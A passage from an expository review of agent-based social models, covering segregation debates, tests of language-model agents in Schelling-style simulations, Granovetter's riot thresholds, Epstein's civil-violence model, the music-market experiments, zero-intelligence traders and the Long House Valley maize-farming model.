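According to van de Rijt and colleagues, Mare eventually acknowledged the error to them and showed them corrected results for β from 1 to 5 that agreed with theirs. In *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) say they found a mistake in their code while preparing it for public release. They withdrew the claim about high values of β, accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation, and released the corrected program. The paper appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in January 2009.

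They still held that the shape of preferences matters. When β is below about 5, thresholds segregate a city more than gradual preferences do. When β is higher, they argue, gradual preferences only segregate it *faster*. Someone with gradual preferences who lives in a neighbourhood where 60% of residents are like them still finds one with 80% more attractive. Someone whose threshold is met by both is indifferent between them, so only people below their threshold add to segregation by moving, and their number falls over time.

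Van de Rijt and colleagues had stopped after a million steps, when each of the city's 212,500 residents had been picked fewer than five times on average. With β = 55, segregation under gradual preferences reached its maximum at around three million steps. When Bruch and Mare continued to 20 million, segregation under threshold preferences was still catching up, and they expect the two to end at the same level. They seem to be right on this point, so the claim that gradual preferences produce more segregation should be changed to say that they produce it sooner.

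The two sides also disagreed about what the randomness stands for. In their reply, Bruch and Mare say it includes everything about a home that the researcher has not measured, such as clean air or a nearby beach, and differences in how much people care about these things. But van de Rijt and colleagues had already argued in their original comment that it cannot stand for lasting attractions, such as good schools or a nearby job. Someone who moved for the schools would stay for them even if they disliked the neighbourhood's racial mix, but the simulation draws the random element afresh each time it picks a person.

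Low values of β make people move far too often. The city has 37,500 vacant homes, and at β = 1 none of them is more than 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as any other. A person's present home gets no special weight, so the chance that they stay in it is below one in 10,000. The mixed city at β = 1 therefore consists of people who move nearly every time they can, which is unrealistic even though replacing the threshold made their opinions more realistic.

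### People who want a mixture

Van de Rijt and colleagues also simulated residents who like an even mix best. For these residents, a neighbourhood's desirability rises linearly from 0 with no like neighbours to 1 when half are alike, then falls to 0.25 when all are. They still segregate if β is high enough, because a single arrival or departure upsets an even mix and everyone would rather be in a large majority than in a small minority. If the same residents consider any share of like neighbours from a quarter to three-quarters equally good, the city stays mixed.

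Bruch and Mare dismissed the version with a peak as too artificial to be informative, since only a neighbourhood split exactly 50–50 fully satisfies anyone. Black respondents in Detroit were much more flexible: at least 85% of them would live in any neighbourhood from 29% to 86% white. The index stayed near 0.1 when Bruch and Mare gave both groups the preferences of Black respondents. It became very high when both groups had the preferences of white respondents, and high when each group had its own. So in their corrected model, white residents' preferences keep the city segregated.

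The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. An all-or-nothing preference can promote or prevent segregation, depending on which neighbourhoods people are indifferent between. If they are indifferent across a wide range of mixed neighbourhoods, they do not react when a few neighbours change, so a mixed city can withstand small accidental changes. A threshold at one half also creates indifference, but among neighbourhoods where one's own group is the majority, including completely segregated ones.

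### Do real households move?

All of this assumes that people react to their neighbours' race. It is hard to test whether they do, because a neighbourhood's schools, shops and prospects often change along with its population. In *Distinguishing Causes of Neighborhood Racial Change*, Bayer, Casey and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by comparing homeowners on the same block. Some had a new neighbour of another race move in next door, and others had one move in two or three doors away on the same side of the street. Both groups have the same schools and shops, and which house on a block comes up for sale is largely chance.

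Bayer and colleagues matched records of home sales in large American metropolitan areas with the reports that lenders must file on mortgage applicants, which include race and income. In a March 2024 draft, they estimate that having a different-race neighbour next door, rather than slightly further away, makes Black owners about 5% more likely to move and white owners about 3% more likely. These are relative increases, so if 100 white owners would have moved anyway, about 103 do. The figures are lower bounds on the full reaction because owners two or three doors away may also be reacting.

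They checked several other explanations:

- **Disruption:** a new next-door neighbour of the *same* race had only a small and statistically insignificant effect.
- **Income:** owners were more likely to leave when the newcomer's income was low, but allowing for this did not change the estimated effect of race.
- **Quality of the spot:** later resale prices were no different for homes next door to the newcomer, so a hidden local problem is unlikely to be driving people out.

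White owners reacted most strongly to newcomers with low incomes and hardly at all to those with high incomes. They also reacted more strongly where houses stand close together than at suburban densities. Black owners' reactions varied little with income. Based on the Detroit cards, one would expect Black owners to react less than white owners, but there is no sign of that here.

Bayer and colleagues have evidence for the first link in Schelling's feedback loop. Some people do leave because of a neighbour's race, even today and after taking the neighbour's income into account. But a modeller can't set β from their estimates, because the field study measures only the difference between the effects of near and slightly less near neighbours, while Bruch and Mare's model counts a neighbour next door and one two doors away equally. The field study also doesn't track who replaces the people who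 leave.

### Language models on the checkerboard

The newest attempts at realism replace the mover's formula with a language model. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes a simulation framework and tests it on ten classic agent-based models, including Schelling's. The language-model agents had the same information and the same available actions as the rule-based ones. They ran on GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B in turn.

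The developers scored each run by how closely its outcomes matched the average of the rule-based version, where 1 is a perfect match. Across the ten tasks, reruns of the rule-based version scored 0.911 and the language models scored between 0.885 and 0.900. On segregation, all the scores were near 1 and within a few hundredths of each other.

The researchers also varied how much the agents knew. On a 20 by 20 grid with a threshold of three-eighths, language-model agents that received only the neighbourhood statistics were all satisfied by step 12, much like rule-based agents. Others received a verbal description of the neighbourhood and had to weigh moving costs, patience and confidence in the status quo. These agents tolerated more before moving and were not all satisfied until step 18, but the final map was just as segregated. This supports Schelling's result but gives little reason to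 use a language model, since a modeller could add a moving cost to the original rule in one line.

Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) replaced even less of the rule in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*. On a 20 by 20 board with about 320 agents, one agent used a language model to count its similar neighbours. Each neighbour supplied a sentence, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful", and the model had to infer whether that neighbour shared the agent's preference for blue or red. The two smallest versions of the language model, Qwen3.5, failed. One of them got stuck when it had three neighbours to classify. The two larger versions passed every check.

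With the second-largest version in place, the share of satisfied agents followed the same path as in the original model. A single agent could hardly have changed that path, because one agent in 320 is 0.3% of the population and the researchers estimated the share only to within an interval of up to 0.1. The running time, however, rose from about 2 seconds for twenty runs of the original to 8,917 seconds, or almost two and a half hours, for twenty runs with one language-model agent. If all 320 agents had queried the model one after another at that speed, the twenty runs would have taken about a month.

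Researchers can make fewer calls to the language model by letting similar households share an answer. *SocioVerse2* did this in a simulation of Chicago with 19,235 weighted agents of 241 types in 781 census tracts. It used DeepSeek-V3 to determine whether households were content and where they would move, based on safety, schools, housing costs and transport as well as race. Even with shared answers, one run of 15 steps needed about 275,000 calls.

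The developers took Chicago's actual population pattern in 2010 and moved 15% of households at random before starting the simulation. These moves lowered the index of dissimilarity between Black and white residents from 0.835 to 0.716. By the end of the simulation the index had risen to 0.782, so the simulated households restored a little over half of the lost segregation. They restored about 70% of the segregation lost between Hispanic and white residents.

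This is a better test than a checkerboard, but it is easier to pass than it looks. Most households started in their historical locations, so the run shows that segregation can maintain itself but not how it arose. To prevent runaway sorting, the developers also gave each type of household an ideal share of neighbours of its own type, and limited how many households could move and how many could enter a tract. Those limits may account for part of the agreement with the census.

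### What the language model brings with it

Liu and colleagues left more to the language model. They simulated a block of 32 homes in mid-century America over twenty half-year periods, using four language models. The block was 30% Black at the start, and new households moved into vacated homes in pairs, one white and one Black. In each experiment they added the same sentence to every household's description, regardless of race, and counted who left.

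| Sentence added to every household's description | White households leaving per period | Black households leaving per period |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 3.4% |
| Would rather not have mostly unlike neighbours | 11.2% | 5.2% |
| Would rather have mostly like neighbours | 8.7% | 3.8% |
| Would rather not live beside unlike families | 12.7% | 5.9% |
| Expects similar neighbours to leave before long | 10.4% | 5.9% |
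| Feels that the house and street are part of who they are | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Thinks better of new neighbours after getting to know them | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Wants the children to grow up among different kinds of people | 3.8% | 3.1% |
| Counts on neighbours to look out for the block | 4.8% | 2.5% |

The four sentences about avoiding others or expecting flight all widened the gap between white and Black departures. Of the other four, only the wish for a mixed childhood clearly narrowed it. Households with the sentence about getting to know new neighbours directed a smaller share of their main actions towards neighbours (34%) than households without it (43%).

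In the first row of the table, where households had been given no preference, white households left faster than Black ones. White households were also the large majority at the start, so in Schelling's checkerboard model the Black households would have been the discontented ones. A preference for neighbours mostly like themselves should also have made Black households leave first, but it mainly increased white departures. The white majority shrank as new households arrived, which may explain part of this. But the language models were also trained on a great deal of text about white flight in mid-century America and probably reproduced some of it, in which case the simulation starts with the pattern it is supposed to explain.

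Small choices in the instructions also mattered. When households could pick any number of actions, they chatted and did chores, and at least one household decided to move in only one of six trial runs. When they had to pick a single action, at least one decided to move in all six. Liu and colleagues also found from the logs that their program had failed to carry out some decisions to move, and they fixed it before testing any of the sentences. The choice of language model can matter too. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, ran a version in which agents cared about crowding instead of colour. With some models, the agents put their own comfort first, while with others they gave it up for the good of the whole city.

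Each attempt at realism therefore added assumptions. Gradual preferences needed a value for β, and whether the city segregated depended on that value. A language model adds far more assumptions, and nobody can list them or set them to zero. To find out whether a realistic detail matters, a modeller has to change only that detail and compare the results with those of the simple version, as van de Rijt and colleagues did when they tried both shapes of preference at each value of β.

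Tang and Törnberg (2026), in *Beyond Black-Box Agents*, avoid part of the problem by having a language model write the rules before the simulation starts. Ordinary code then runs them, so the simulation needs no further calls to the model. Given a description of the situation, their system produced a rule under which a person moves if

α × (share of like neighbours) + (1 − α) × (share of vacant squares nearby)

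is below a set level. With 300 people on a 20 by 20 board, clusters formed much as they did for Schelling. Segregation was highest when the required level was between 0.5 and 0.6, and lowest when it was below 0.1 or above 0.7.

Tang and Törnberg warn that this may be *data leakage*, meaning that the language model reproduced a published finding from its training data. Schelling's model is so well known that recovering it proves little. They also think the term for vacant squares clarifies Schelling's mechanism without changing it, but the term can change who moves. If α is one half and the required level is 0.4, a person with half like neighbours scores 0.25 and moves when no nearby square is vacant, but scores 0.5 and stays when half of them are. Schelling's people would stay in both cases. At least anyone who reads the rule can find this difference by simple arithmetic, which is not possible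 when the language model makes each decision itself.

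## Riot thresholds and hit songs: why similar groups end differently

Schelling's residents look at their neighbours before they decide whether to move. People in an angry crowd may also look around before they decide whether to riot, because the risk of arrest falls as more people join. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, adapted Schelling's idea of a threshold to any choice between two options whose costs and benefits depend on how many other people choose each one. His examples include strikes, voting, birth control and walking out of a boring lecture. (Schelling had a similar "tipping model" for neighbourhoods, which, Hegselmann remarks, is now better known as Granovetter's.)

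In a riot, a person's threshold is the number of people they would have to see rioting before they joined in. Someone with a threshold of 0 will riot alone, and Granovetter calls such people instigators. People can join in without approving, so a threshold describes only what they would do. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't particularly want to break the law but went along because they would have lost status if they refused.

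### One person in a hundred

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the instigator still breaks the window, but everyone else will join only after seeing at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, and 99 of the 100 people are the same. Yet newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second.

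To find the final number of rioters in any crowd, let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or less. If a share r(t) of the crowd is rioting at one moment, then everyone with a threshold up to r(t) will be rioting at the next, so

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

The calculation starts with nobody rioting and repeats until the number of rioters stops changing. This happens at the first level where F(r) = r, because everyone willing to riot is then already rioting. On a graph, this is where the curve F first meets the 45-degree line. In the original crowd, one rioter makes two people willing, two make three, and so on, so the curve stays just one person above the line, and changing one threshold can make them meet.

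Thresholds in a real crowd are unlikely to be so evenly spread, so Granovetter also tried a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. He kept the average threshold at 25 and varied only the standard deviation, which measures the spread. As the standard deviation increases, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation reaches about 12.2.

The table shows the results of his formula on either side of the jump. With a standard deviation of 12, about two-thirds of people have thresholds between 13 and 37. With a standard deviation of 13, the range is 12 to 38.

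| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rioters, standard deviation 12 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rioters, standard deviation 13 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 23 | 45 | 94 | 100 |

The riot in the less varied crowd stalls at four people because nobody else has a threshold of four or lower. In the more varied crowd, the riot grows slowly until the number of rioters reaches the middle of the distribution, where most of the thresholds are. Granovetter saw no obvious sociological reason for the jump, and anyone who compared only the average attitudes of the two crowds would miss the cause.

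Friendships can also change the result. Suppose people count each friend twice. Someone with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 of 100 people rioting would normally stay out. But if 15 of their 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, they count 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and join. When Granovetter's co-worker Douglas Danforth simulated random friendships in the crowd with thresholds from 0 to 99, the most common outcome was one rioter instead of 100.

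### People who act out of turn

The people in Granovetter's model always follow their thresholds exactly. If one bystander in the crowd that stops at one rioter threw a stone too early by mistake, there would be two rioters, which is enough for the two people with threshold 2 to join, and then everyone else.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, allowed for such mistakes. In their version, a person riots with probability

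p = 1 / (1 + exp(m(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the crowd now rioting, and m sets how strictly people keep to their thresholds, much as β did in the segregation models. With m = 0.2, someone whose threshold is 10 points above the current level joins 12% of the time, and someone 25 points short joins less than 1% of the time. Rioters can also drop out.

Macy and Evtushenko drew 100 crowds of 100 people from a population at Granovetter's jump, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people kept strictly to their thresholds, nearly everyone rioted in a quarter of the crowds, but not in the rest. When people sometimes departed from their thresholds (m = 0.2), nearly everyone in every crowd was rioting within about 25 rounds, or about 10 rounds in crowds of 1,000. Crowds of 10 remained almost as unpredictable as before, because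 they had few people who might join the riot by mistake.

So a large crowd can become more predictable when the individuals in it are less predictable. The extreme sensitivity to one person in Granovetter's model holds mainly for small groups, short periods or people who never act out of turn. But where a population had too few instigators to start a riot, occasional mistakes started riots in some crowds and not in others, which left the outcome unpredictable.

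### Epstein's rebels and police

Everyone in Granovetter's basic model sees the whole crowd, and nobody's threshold changes. Epstein, in *Modeling civil violence* (2002), scattered people and police officers over a grid, where they see only what is near them. Each person has a perceived hardship H, a random number between 0 and 1. Everyone agrees on the government's legitimacy L, which also lies between 0 and 1. A person's grievance is

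G = H(1 − L)

so hardship causes no grievance against a government whose legitimacy is complete. Epstein's example is London during the Blitz. People estimate their risk of arrest from the number of officers C and active rebels A within sight, counting themselves as a rebel:

P = 1 − exp(−2.3 × C/A)

One officer and one rebel give a risk of 90%. Each person also has a random level of risk aversion R between 0 and 1, and rebels if

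G − R × P > 0.1

An agent with hardship H = 0.9 and risk aversion R = 0.2 has a grievance of 0.18 when legitimacy is 0.8. If the agent sees one officer and no other rebels, R × P, the risk aversion times the estimated chance of arrest, is also 0.18, so the agent stays quiet. If four others are already rebelling, P falls to 37% and R × P to 0.07, and the agent joins. In Granovetter's terms this agent's threshold is four, but it drops to zero as soon as the officer walks away. Epstein was surprised to see his agents rebel when the police left and go quiet when they came back.

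In each round, every person and officer moves to a random spot within their field of vision. Each officer then arrests a rebel they can see, who goes to jail for a random term. With about 1,100 people on the grid, long quiet periods alternated with sudden outbursts, which began when rebels happened to gather where there were few police. Epstein counted an outburst whenever more than 50 people were rebelling. Over 100,000 rounds, the gaps between outbursts averaged 60 rounds, but their standard deviation was 55, so the average was little help in predicting when the next one would start.

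He then compared two ways for a government to lose legitimacy, both starting from 0.9. In the first run, legitimacy fell by about a percentage point per round to 0.2 (or to zero; Epstein gives both figures), and no outburst followed. In the second, it fell only to 0.7 but did so in a single step, and rebellion rose sharply. More people ended up in jail in the second run.

This follows from the joining rule. At a legitimacy of 0.9, nobody's grievance can exceed 0.1, so nobody rebels even if there are no police. At 0.89, only the 9% of people with the greatest hardship could rebel, and few of them would do so in front of an officer. The police arrest these early rebels one by one. After a sudden drop to 0.7, two-thirds of the population would rebel if they saw no police, and about 7% (some 75 people) would rebel however many police were watching, which would lower the risk for the people around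 them.

Epstein concludes that revolutionaries should save up one damaging exposé instead of publishing petty scandals every day. This advice depends on the jail terms, which had no upper limit in either run and so kept most early rebels locked up. If they had soon come out still as angry, a slow decline in legitimacy might have been less safe for the government.

Gradual cuts in *police numbers* did lead to a sudden, widespread rebellion. At some point one more small cut was enough to set it off, presumably because the remaining officers could no longer arrest early rebels before others joined them.

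Epstein wanted to know whether simple rules could produce recognisable patterns of unrest, and they did. He did not try to measure hardship or legitimacy in a real country. The police in his model never change sides, which is a serious omission for modelling revolutions. *A dynamic model of nonviolent resistance strategy* (2022) lets security forces defect. According to *An agent-based model of urban insurgence* (2018), Fonoberova and colleagues extended Epstein's model and validated it against crime data from 5,660 US cities. But crime differs from rebellion, so a good match with crime data is little evidence of how regimes fall.

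### Eight separate music charts

Nobody can rerun a real riot to see whether it would have died out, but Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) found a way to rerun the history of a pop chart in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They built a website with 48 songs by unknown bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers. Participants could listen to as many songs as they liked. They rated each song they heard from one to five stars and could then download it.

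The website randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the band and song names. The others went into eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier participants *in the same world* had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero. Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, each time with about 700 people per world and 1,400 in the independent group. The first time, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. The second time, they appeared in a single column, with the most downloaded song at the top in the eight worlds.

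The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has nearly all of them. In both experiments, all eight worlds were more unequal than the independent group. The researchers measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs. Some difference would arise by chance alone, so they compared the result with the difference between random halves of the independent group. The worlds differed significantly more than the halves did.

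The songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly, and its least favorite songs rarely became popular, but almost any other result was possible. A song could easily gain a small lead, since the average song in the first experiment had only about 17 downloads per world.

Both inequality and unpredictability were greater in the second experiment, which suggests that a stronger social signal has a stronger effect. This comparison is less secure than the others because the layout changed along with the ranking, and the participants were different too. In the first experiment 36% of them were female, compared with 74% in the second.

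Salganik and colleagues conclude that experts fail to pick hits because there are "inherent limits" on prediction, however much they know about the songs or the audience. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) argues that the limits are narrower. He split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half and checked how closely each half's ranking matched that of the independent group. In the first experiment the average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.78, close to the 0.79 expected from independent listeners. In the second, which used the ranked list, it rose from 0.57 to 0.66, still short of the benchmark of 0.75. The worlds were therefore generally moving back towards the listeners' own preferences, though one with the ranked list had moved slightly further away.

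Van de Rijt's explanation uses the same 45-degree line as Granovetter's. A false lead can last only if newcomers choose the inferior option at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15% of people would choose an option on their own, but by chance it gets 95% of the early choices. If newcomers compromise between their own taste and the crowd's, they choose it about 55% of the time. Its share then falls, the next people feel less pressure to choose it, and the lead disappears.

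He tested this on 5,068 people, who chose between two options in each of seven cases, including wallpapers, pieces of music and election candidates. He gave the less popular option, which 31% to 41% of people chose independently, a fake lead of about 93%. In all seven cases, the lead disappeared and the more popular option won. In another version, each newcomer saw only the choices of two random predecessors, and so often didn't see an option that few had chosen. The less popular option then kept its lead in two of the seven cases.

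Van de Rijt does not dispute that social influence made market shares less predictable. Someone who knew what independent listeners liked could usually predict which of two songs with very different appeal would be more popular in the long run, but not by how much.

### Which outcome, and how likely?

The case against precise prediction runs as follows.

1. Feedback amplifies small differences. Each extra rioter or download makes the next one more likely.
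2. Nobody can see the thresholds in advance. When a riot stops at one person, an observer learns only that the other 99 have thresholds above 1. They might all be one step from rioting, or they might never riot.
3. Chance determines who is there at the start. Suppose thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a city and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculates a 37% chance that the crowd has no instigator, and a 14% chance that it has one instigator but nobody with threshold 1. About half of such gatherings therefore end with at most one rioter, although the city has not changed.
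4. The outcome is path dependent, as it was on Schelling's checkerboard.
5. People react to forecasts. Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd astray*, turned the music chart upside down for 12,207 participants, and for most songs the false popularity became real over time. A confident forecast of a hit could do the same, while a forecast of a riot might bring out enough police to prevent it.

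Thresholds are hard to observe, but researchers can sometimes estimate them. Granovetter describes a test by David Dozier, who knew when women in 23 Korean villages had first used birth control. Dozier used 18 of the villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted adoption in the other five. The model did far better than an ordinary regression when the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less than half. The test was not a true forecast, because Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics beforehand.

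Even if all five steps are correct, they show only that a modeller can't know which outcome will occur. The modeller may still be able to work out the range of outcomes, their odds and the effect of an intervention. For example, Epstein's article includes a second model, in which members of two ethnic groups may kill one another. With legitimacy (here, each group's acceptance of the other's right to exist) at 0.8 and no peacekeepers, one group wiped out the other in all 30 runs, but which group won was random. Epstein then added peacekeepers and ran the model 50 times for each size of force. Larger forces delayed the genocide on average, but even with the largest, it sometimes happened within tens of rounds and sometimes had not happened after 15,000. A planner who trusted this model would know that sending more peacekeepers helps, but not whether a particular mission would succeed.

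Odds can also explain differences between places. Suppose each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot. A city with one gathering has a 90% chance of avoiding a riot, and a city with ten has only a 35% chance, even if their residents are equally angry. Granovetter suggests that this could explain a finding by the sociologist Seymour Spilerman about the American disorders of the 1960s. The size of a city's Black population predicted how many disorders it had, while conditions in the city hardly mattered. (Whether modellers should publish such odds as forecasts is in dispute, as the section on epidemics and the economy explains.)

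Amplifying feedback does not always make outcomes unpredictable. If the bell-shaped distribution of thresholds in Granovetter's crowd has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 12.2, about ten people start rioting without any encouragement, and at almost every later stage at least ten more people are willing to riot than are already rioting. Nearly everyone ends up rioting, and removing any one person makes almost no difference. The outcome depends on individuals only when, at some stage, the number of people willing to riot is close to the number already rioting.

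Feedback that dampens a trend also makes outcomes more predictable. In Epstein's gradual run, arrests removed rebels before they could encourage others. In the music market, many listeners ignored the chart when they disliked a song, and their choices made the chart more accurate for the next person. A riot becomes safer to join as more people take part, whereas a bad song doesn't get better with more downloads. The case against prediction is therefore strongest where the number of people choosing an option changes its value, as in riots, bank runs and competing technologies, and in markets where people never come across the less popular options.

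Social influence is weaker where people can judge the options for themselves and are free to disagree. Van de Rijt points to Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people had to say which of three lines matched another in length. When everyone before them gave the same obviously wrong answer, they repeated it 37% of the time. When one other person gave the right answer, the rate fell to 9%.

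## Random traders and the Long House Valley: how much reasoning agents need

In Granovetter's crowd, changing one person's threshold could reduce a riot of 100 people to a riot of one. In some other settings, the result hardly depends on what any individual is like. Defenders of simple agents often cite two such cases. In one, computer programs that bid at random did about as well in an auction as business students. In the other, a few rules about growing maize reproduced much of the population history of a valley in Arizona. Both results hold, but later work found that they apply more narrowly than they first seemed to.

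### Bidding at random

Stock exchanges use the *double auction*, in which buyers make bids, sellers make asks, and a trade happens whenever a bid is at least as high as an ask. Experimenters had long known that prices in such auctions quickly approach equilibrium, the price at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer. The usual explanation was that everybody tries to get the best deal.

Shyam Sunder found a reason to doubt this while teaching a course on computerised trading at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. *The importance of structural rationality* (Sunder, 2023) describes an auction with six buyers and six sellers, most of them MBA students. Each had private costs or values. One seller, for example, could sell up to six units, the first costing $34 and the second $46, and kept the difference between price and cost. Theory predicted a price between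 $82 and $86. The students did not know this, but prices soon settled in the low eighties. When the students then wrote programs to trade for them, prices started near $100, the middle of the permitted range, and fell to the predicted level, though they fluctuated more.

The students wanted to compete against their teacher, so Sunder and a colleague, Dan Gode, wrote a program too. Its strategy was one line of code. A seller asks a random amount between its cost and $200, and a buyer bids a random amount between zero and its value. The program has no memory, learns nothing and does not try to make a profit, and it only avoids prices at which it would lose money.

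When twelve copies traded with one another, prices jumped around more than the students' prices had, but they still came close to equilibrium. More surprisingly, their *allocative efficiency*, which is the traders' total gain as a share of the largest total gain possible, was about 99%, virtually the same as the students'. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this, but none of the many bugs they found changed the result.

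Gode and Sunder (1993) named these programs in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They also tested programs that ignored costs and values, and prices varied far more widely. They concluded that forbidding losses is enough to bring efficiency close to 100%.

### Four traders

A small example shows how random bidding can do so well. Ann would pay up to $100 for a unit and Bob up to $25. Carl can supply a unit at no cost, and Dora can supply one for $75. The largest possible total gain is $100, when Ann buys from Carl and Bob and Dora don't trade. In each round, everyone names a random price between $0 and $100 that would not lose them money. The highest bidder then buys from the seller with the lowest ask, if the bid is at least as high as the ask. Otherwise, all four name new random prices.

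The auction loses efficiency if Bob outbids Ann or Dora undercuts Carl. If Bob buys from Carl, they gain $25, and Ann and Dora eventually trade for another $25, so half the possible gain is lost. But Bob rarely outbids Ann, because he can never bid more than $25 and she bids less than that only a quarter of the time. In any one round, the chance is about 2% that Bob buys from Carl, 2% that Dora sells to Ann, and 48% that Ann buys from Carl. The wrong pair therefore trades first in 8% of auctions, and average efficiency is 100% − 8% × 50%, or 96%.

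If the four ignore their costs and values, they will all trade sooner or later. The total gain is then $125 − $75 = $50, whoever trades with whom, so efficiency is only 50%. The table shows the same calculation with different values for Bob and costs for Dora.

| Bob's value | Dora's cost | Chance that the wrong pair trades first | Share of gain lost if so | Average efficiency without loss-making bids | Efficiency if traders ignore losses |
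|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $90 | 1% | 80% | 99% | 20% |
| $25 | $75 | 8% | 50% | 96% | 50% |
| $40 | $60 | 19% | 20% | 96% | 80% |

The less Bob values the unit, the more wasteful it would be for him to get it, but the less often he can bid enough to win. This balance comes from the rule that the higher bid wins, without any trader weighing one against the other.

Sunder works out how much each rule of the auction contributes. Suppose only buyers bid, and Ann faces an unlimited number of Bobs who each value the unit at a share v of what she does. The best of their random bids will be practically equal to v. Ann bids less than that with probability v, and the loss is then 1 − v, so the expected loss is

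v(1 − v)

which is never more than a quarter. Efficiency is therefore at least 75%. If the seller had to accept the first bid that came, n Bobs would beat Ann with probability n/(n + 1), just as if the seller had drawn lots. Letting sellers make asks as well raises the minimum from 75% to 81%. Repetition matters too. If the auction ended after a single round, expected efficiency would be only 50%, since a random bid and a random ask between the same limits cross only half the time.

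So the auction's rules account for most of the efficiency. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* makes this point more strongly than the original 1993 experiment did. It replicates the results but shows that they depend crucially on a procedural detail of the auction that earlier readers had missed.

However, "zero intelligence" is a slight exaggeration, because a trader that never bids at a loss has to know what the good is worth to it. Sunder says this condition is so weak that it is almost the budget limit that any market imposes. That is fair in a laboratory, where the experimenter tells each trader the value of every unit. But someone buying a house or a share has to estimate its value, and may get it badly wrong without running out of money.

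### Right gains, wrong price

In *Zero is Not Enough* (1997), Cliff and Bruten showed that random traders can trade far from the equilibrium price. When supply and demand mirror each other, as they do for Ann, Bob, Carl and Dora, random bids and asks tend to meet near the middle, where equilibrium happens to be. Buyers with high values and sellers with low costs also tend to trade early. The traders who remain have values and costs close to the equilibrium price, so the range of possible prices narrows. But if supply and demand are asymmetric, the average price can be far from equilibrium, and Cliff and Bruten could predict the gap from the probabilities alone.

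Suppose ten buyers each value a unit at $100, and twenty sellers can each supply one for $50. The equilibrium price is $50, because at any higher price all twenty sellers want to sell and ten of them can't. Human sellers who couldn't sell would cut their prices, but random sellers keep asking anything from $50 to $200, whether or not they have sold. Random buyers bid anything from zero to $100, so all trades take place between $50 and $100. If buyers and sellers meet at random and split the difference between bid and ask, the average price is $75.

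Efficiency in this market is still 100%, because all ten buyers get a unit and it doesn't matter which sellers supply them. Random traders obtain the whole gain but divide it wrongly. They lack a feedback loop in which a seller who fails to sell lowers the next ask, which forces other sellers to lower theirs.

Dave Cliff designed a simple adaptive trading program called Zero-Intelligence Plus. In *ZIP60*, he cites experiments from 2001 in which it outperformed human traders in markets that contained both.

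Researchers have also tested random trading outside the laboratory, by applying a model in which traders place orders at random to data on eleven stocks from the London Stock Exchange. The model yields formulas that connect the rate at which orders arrive with the behaviour of prices. With only one free parameter, it explained 96% of the variance across the stocks in the spread, which is the gap between the best bid and the best ask, and 76% of the variance in how fast the price drifts. This is an impressive result for a model that leaves out reasoning. But the researchers took the order rates from the data, and any reasoning that made people trade one stock more eagerly than another had already affected those rates. The model therefore explains how a given flow of orders produces a spread, but not why the orders arrive as they do.

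### Maize farmers in Arizona

Long House Valley covers 96 square kilometres of the Navajo reservation in north-eastern Arizona. Ancestors of the modern Pueblo peoples, whom archaeologists have called the Anasazi, farmed maize there for about three thousand years and left around 1300. The valley suits simulation unusually well because it has clear boundaries and researchers have reconstructed its past climate from tree rings, pollen and sediments. *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi* (Axtell, Epstein and colleagues, 2002) used these records to estimate how much maize each hectare could have produced each year. It then put simulated households on the land and ran the model from the year 800.

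The yields depend on the type of land and how dry the year was. *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* (2009), Marco Janssen's analysis of the model, lists them. Land in the north of the valley, for example, produces 617 kg in a severe drought and 1,153 kg in the wettest years, before any adjustment for soil quality.

A household has five members, who need 160 kg of maize each, or 800 kg a year between them. It can store enough for two years. Its rules are as follows:

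1. In April, the household adds the maize in its store to the harvest it expects, which it takes to be the same as last year's. If the total covers the coming year, it stays.
2. If not, it looks for a plot that nobody farms or lives on and that should yield at least 800 kg. It takes the nearest one. If there is none, it leaves the valley.
3. It settles within a kilometre of the new plot, on less productive land that nobody farms, as close to water as possible. If no such place exists, it relaxes these conditions.
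4. When a daughter marries, at about 16, she starts a new household. Each household also has a maximum age, at which it dies out.

A household with 300 kg in store and a harvest of 450 kg last year expects to have 750 kg, so it moves. With another 50 kg, it would have stayed. No household plans more than a year ahead, shares food with its neighbours or asks where they are going.

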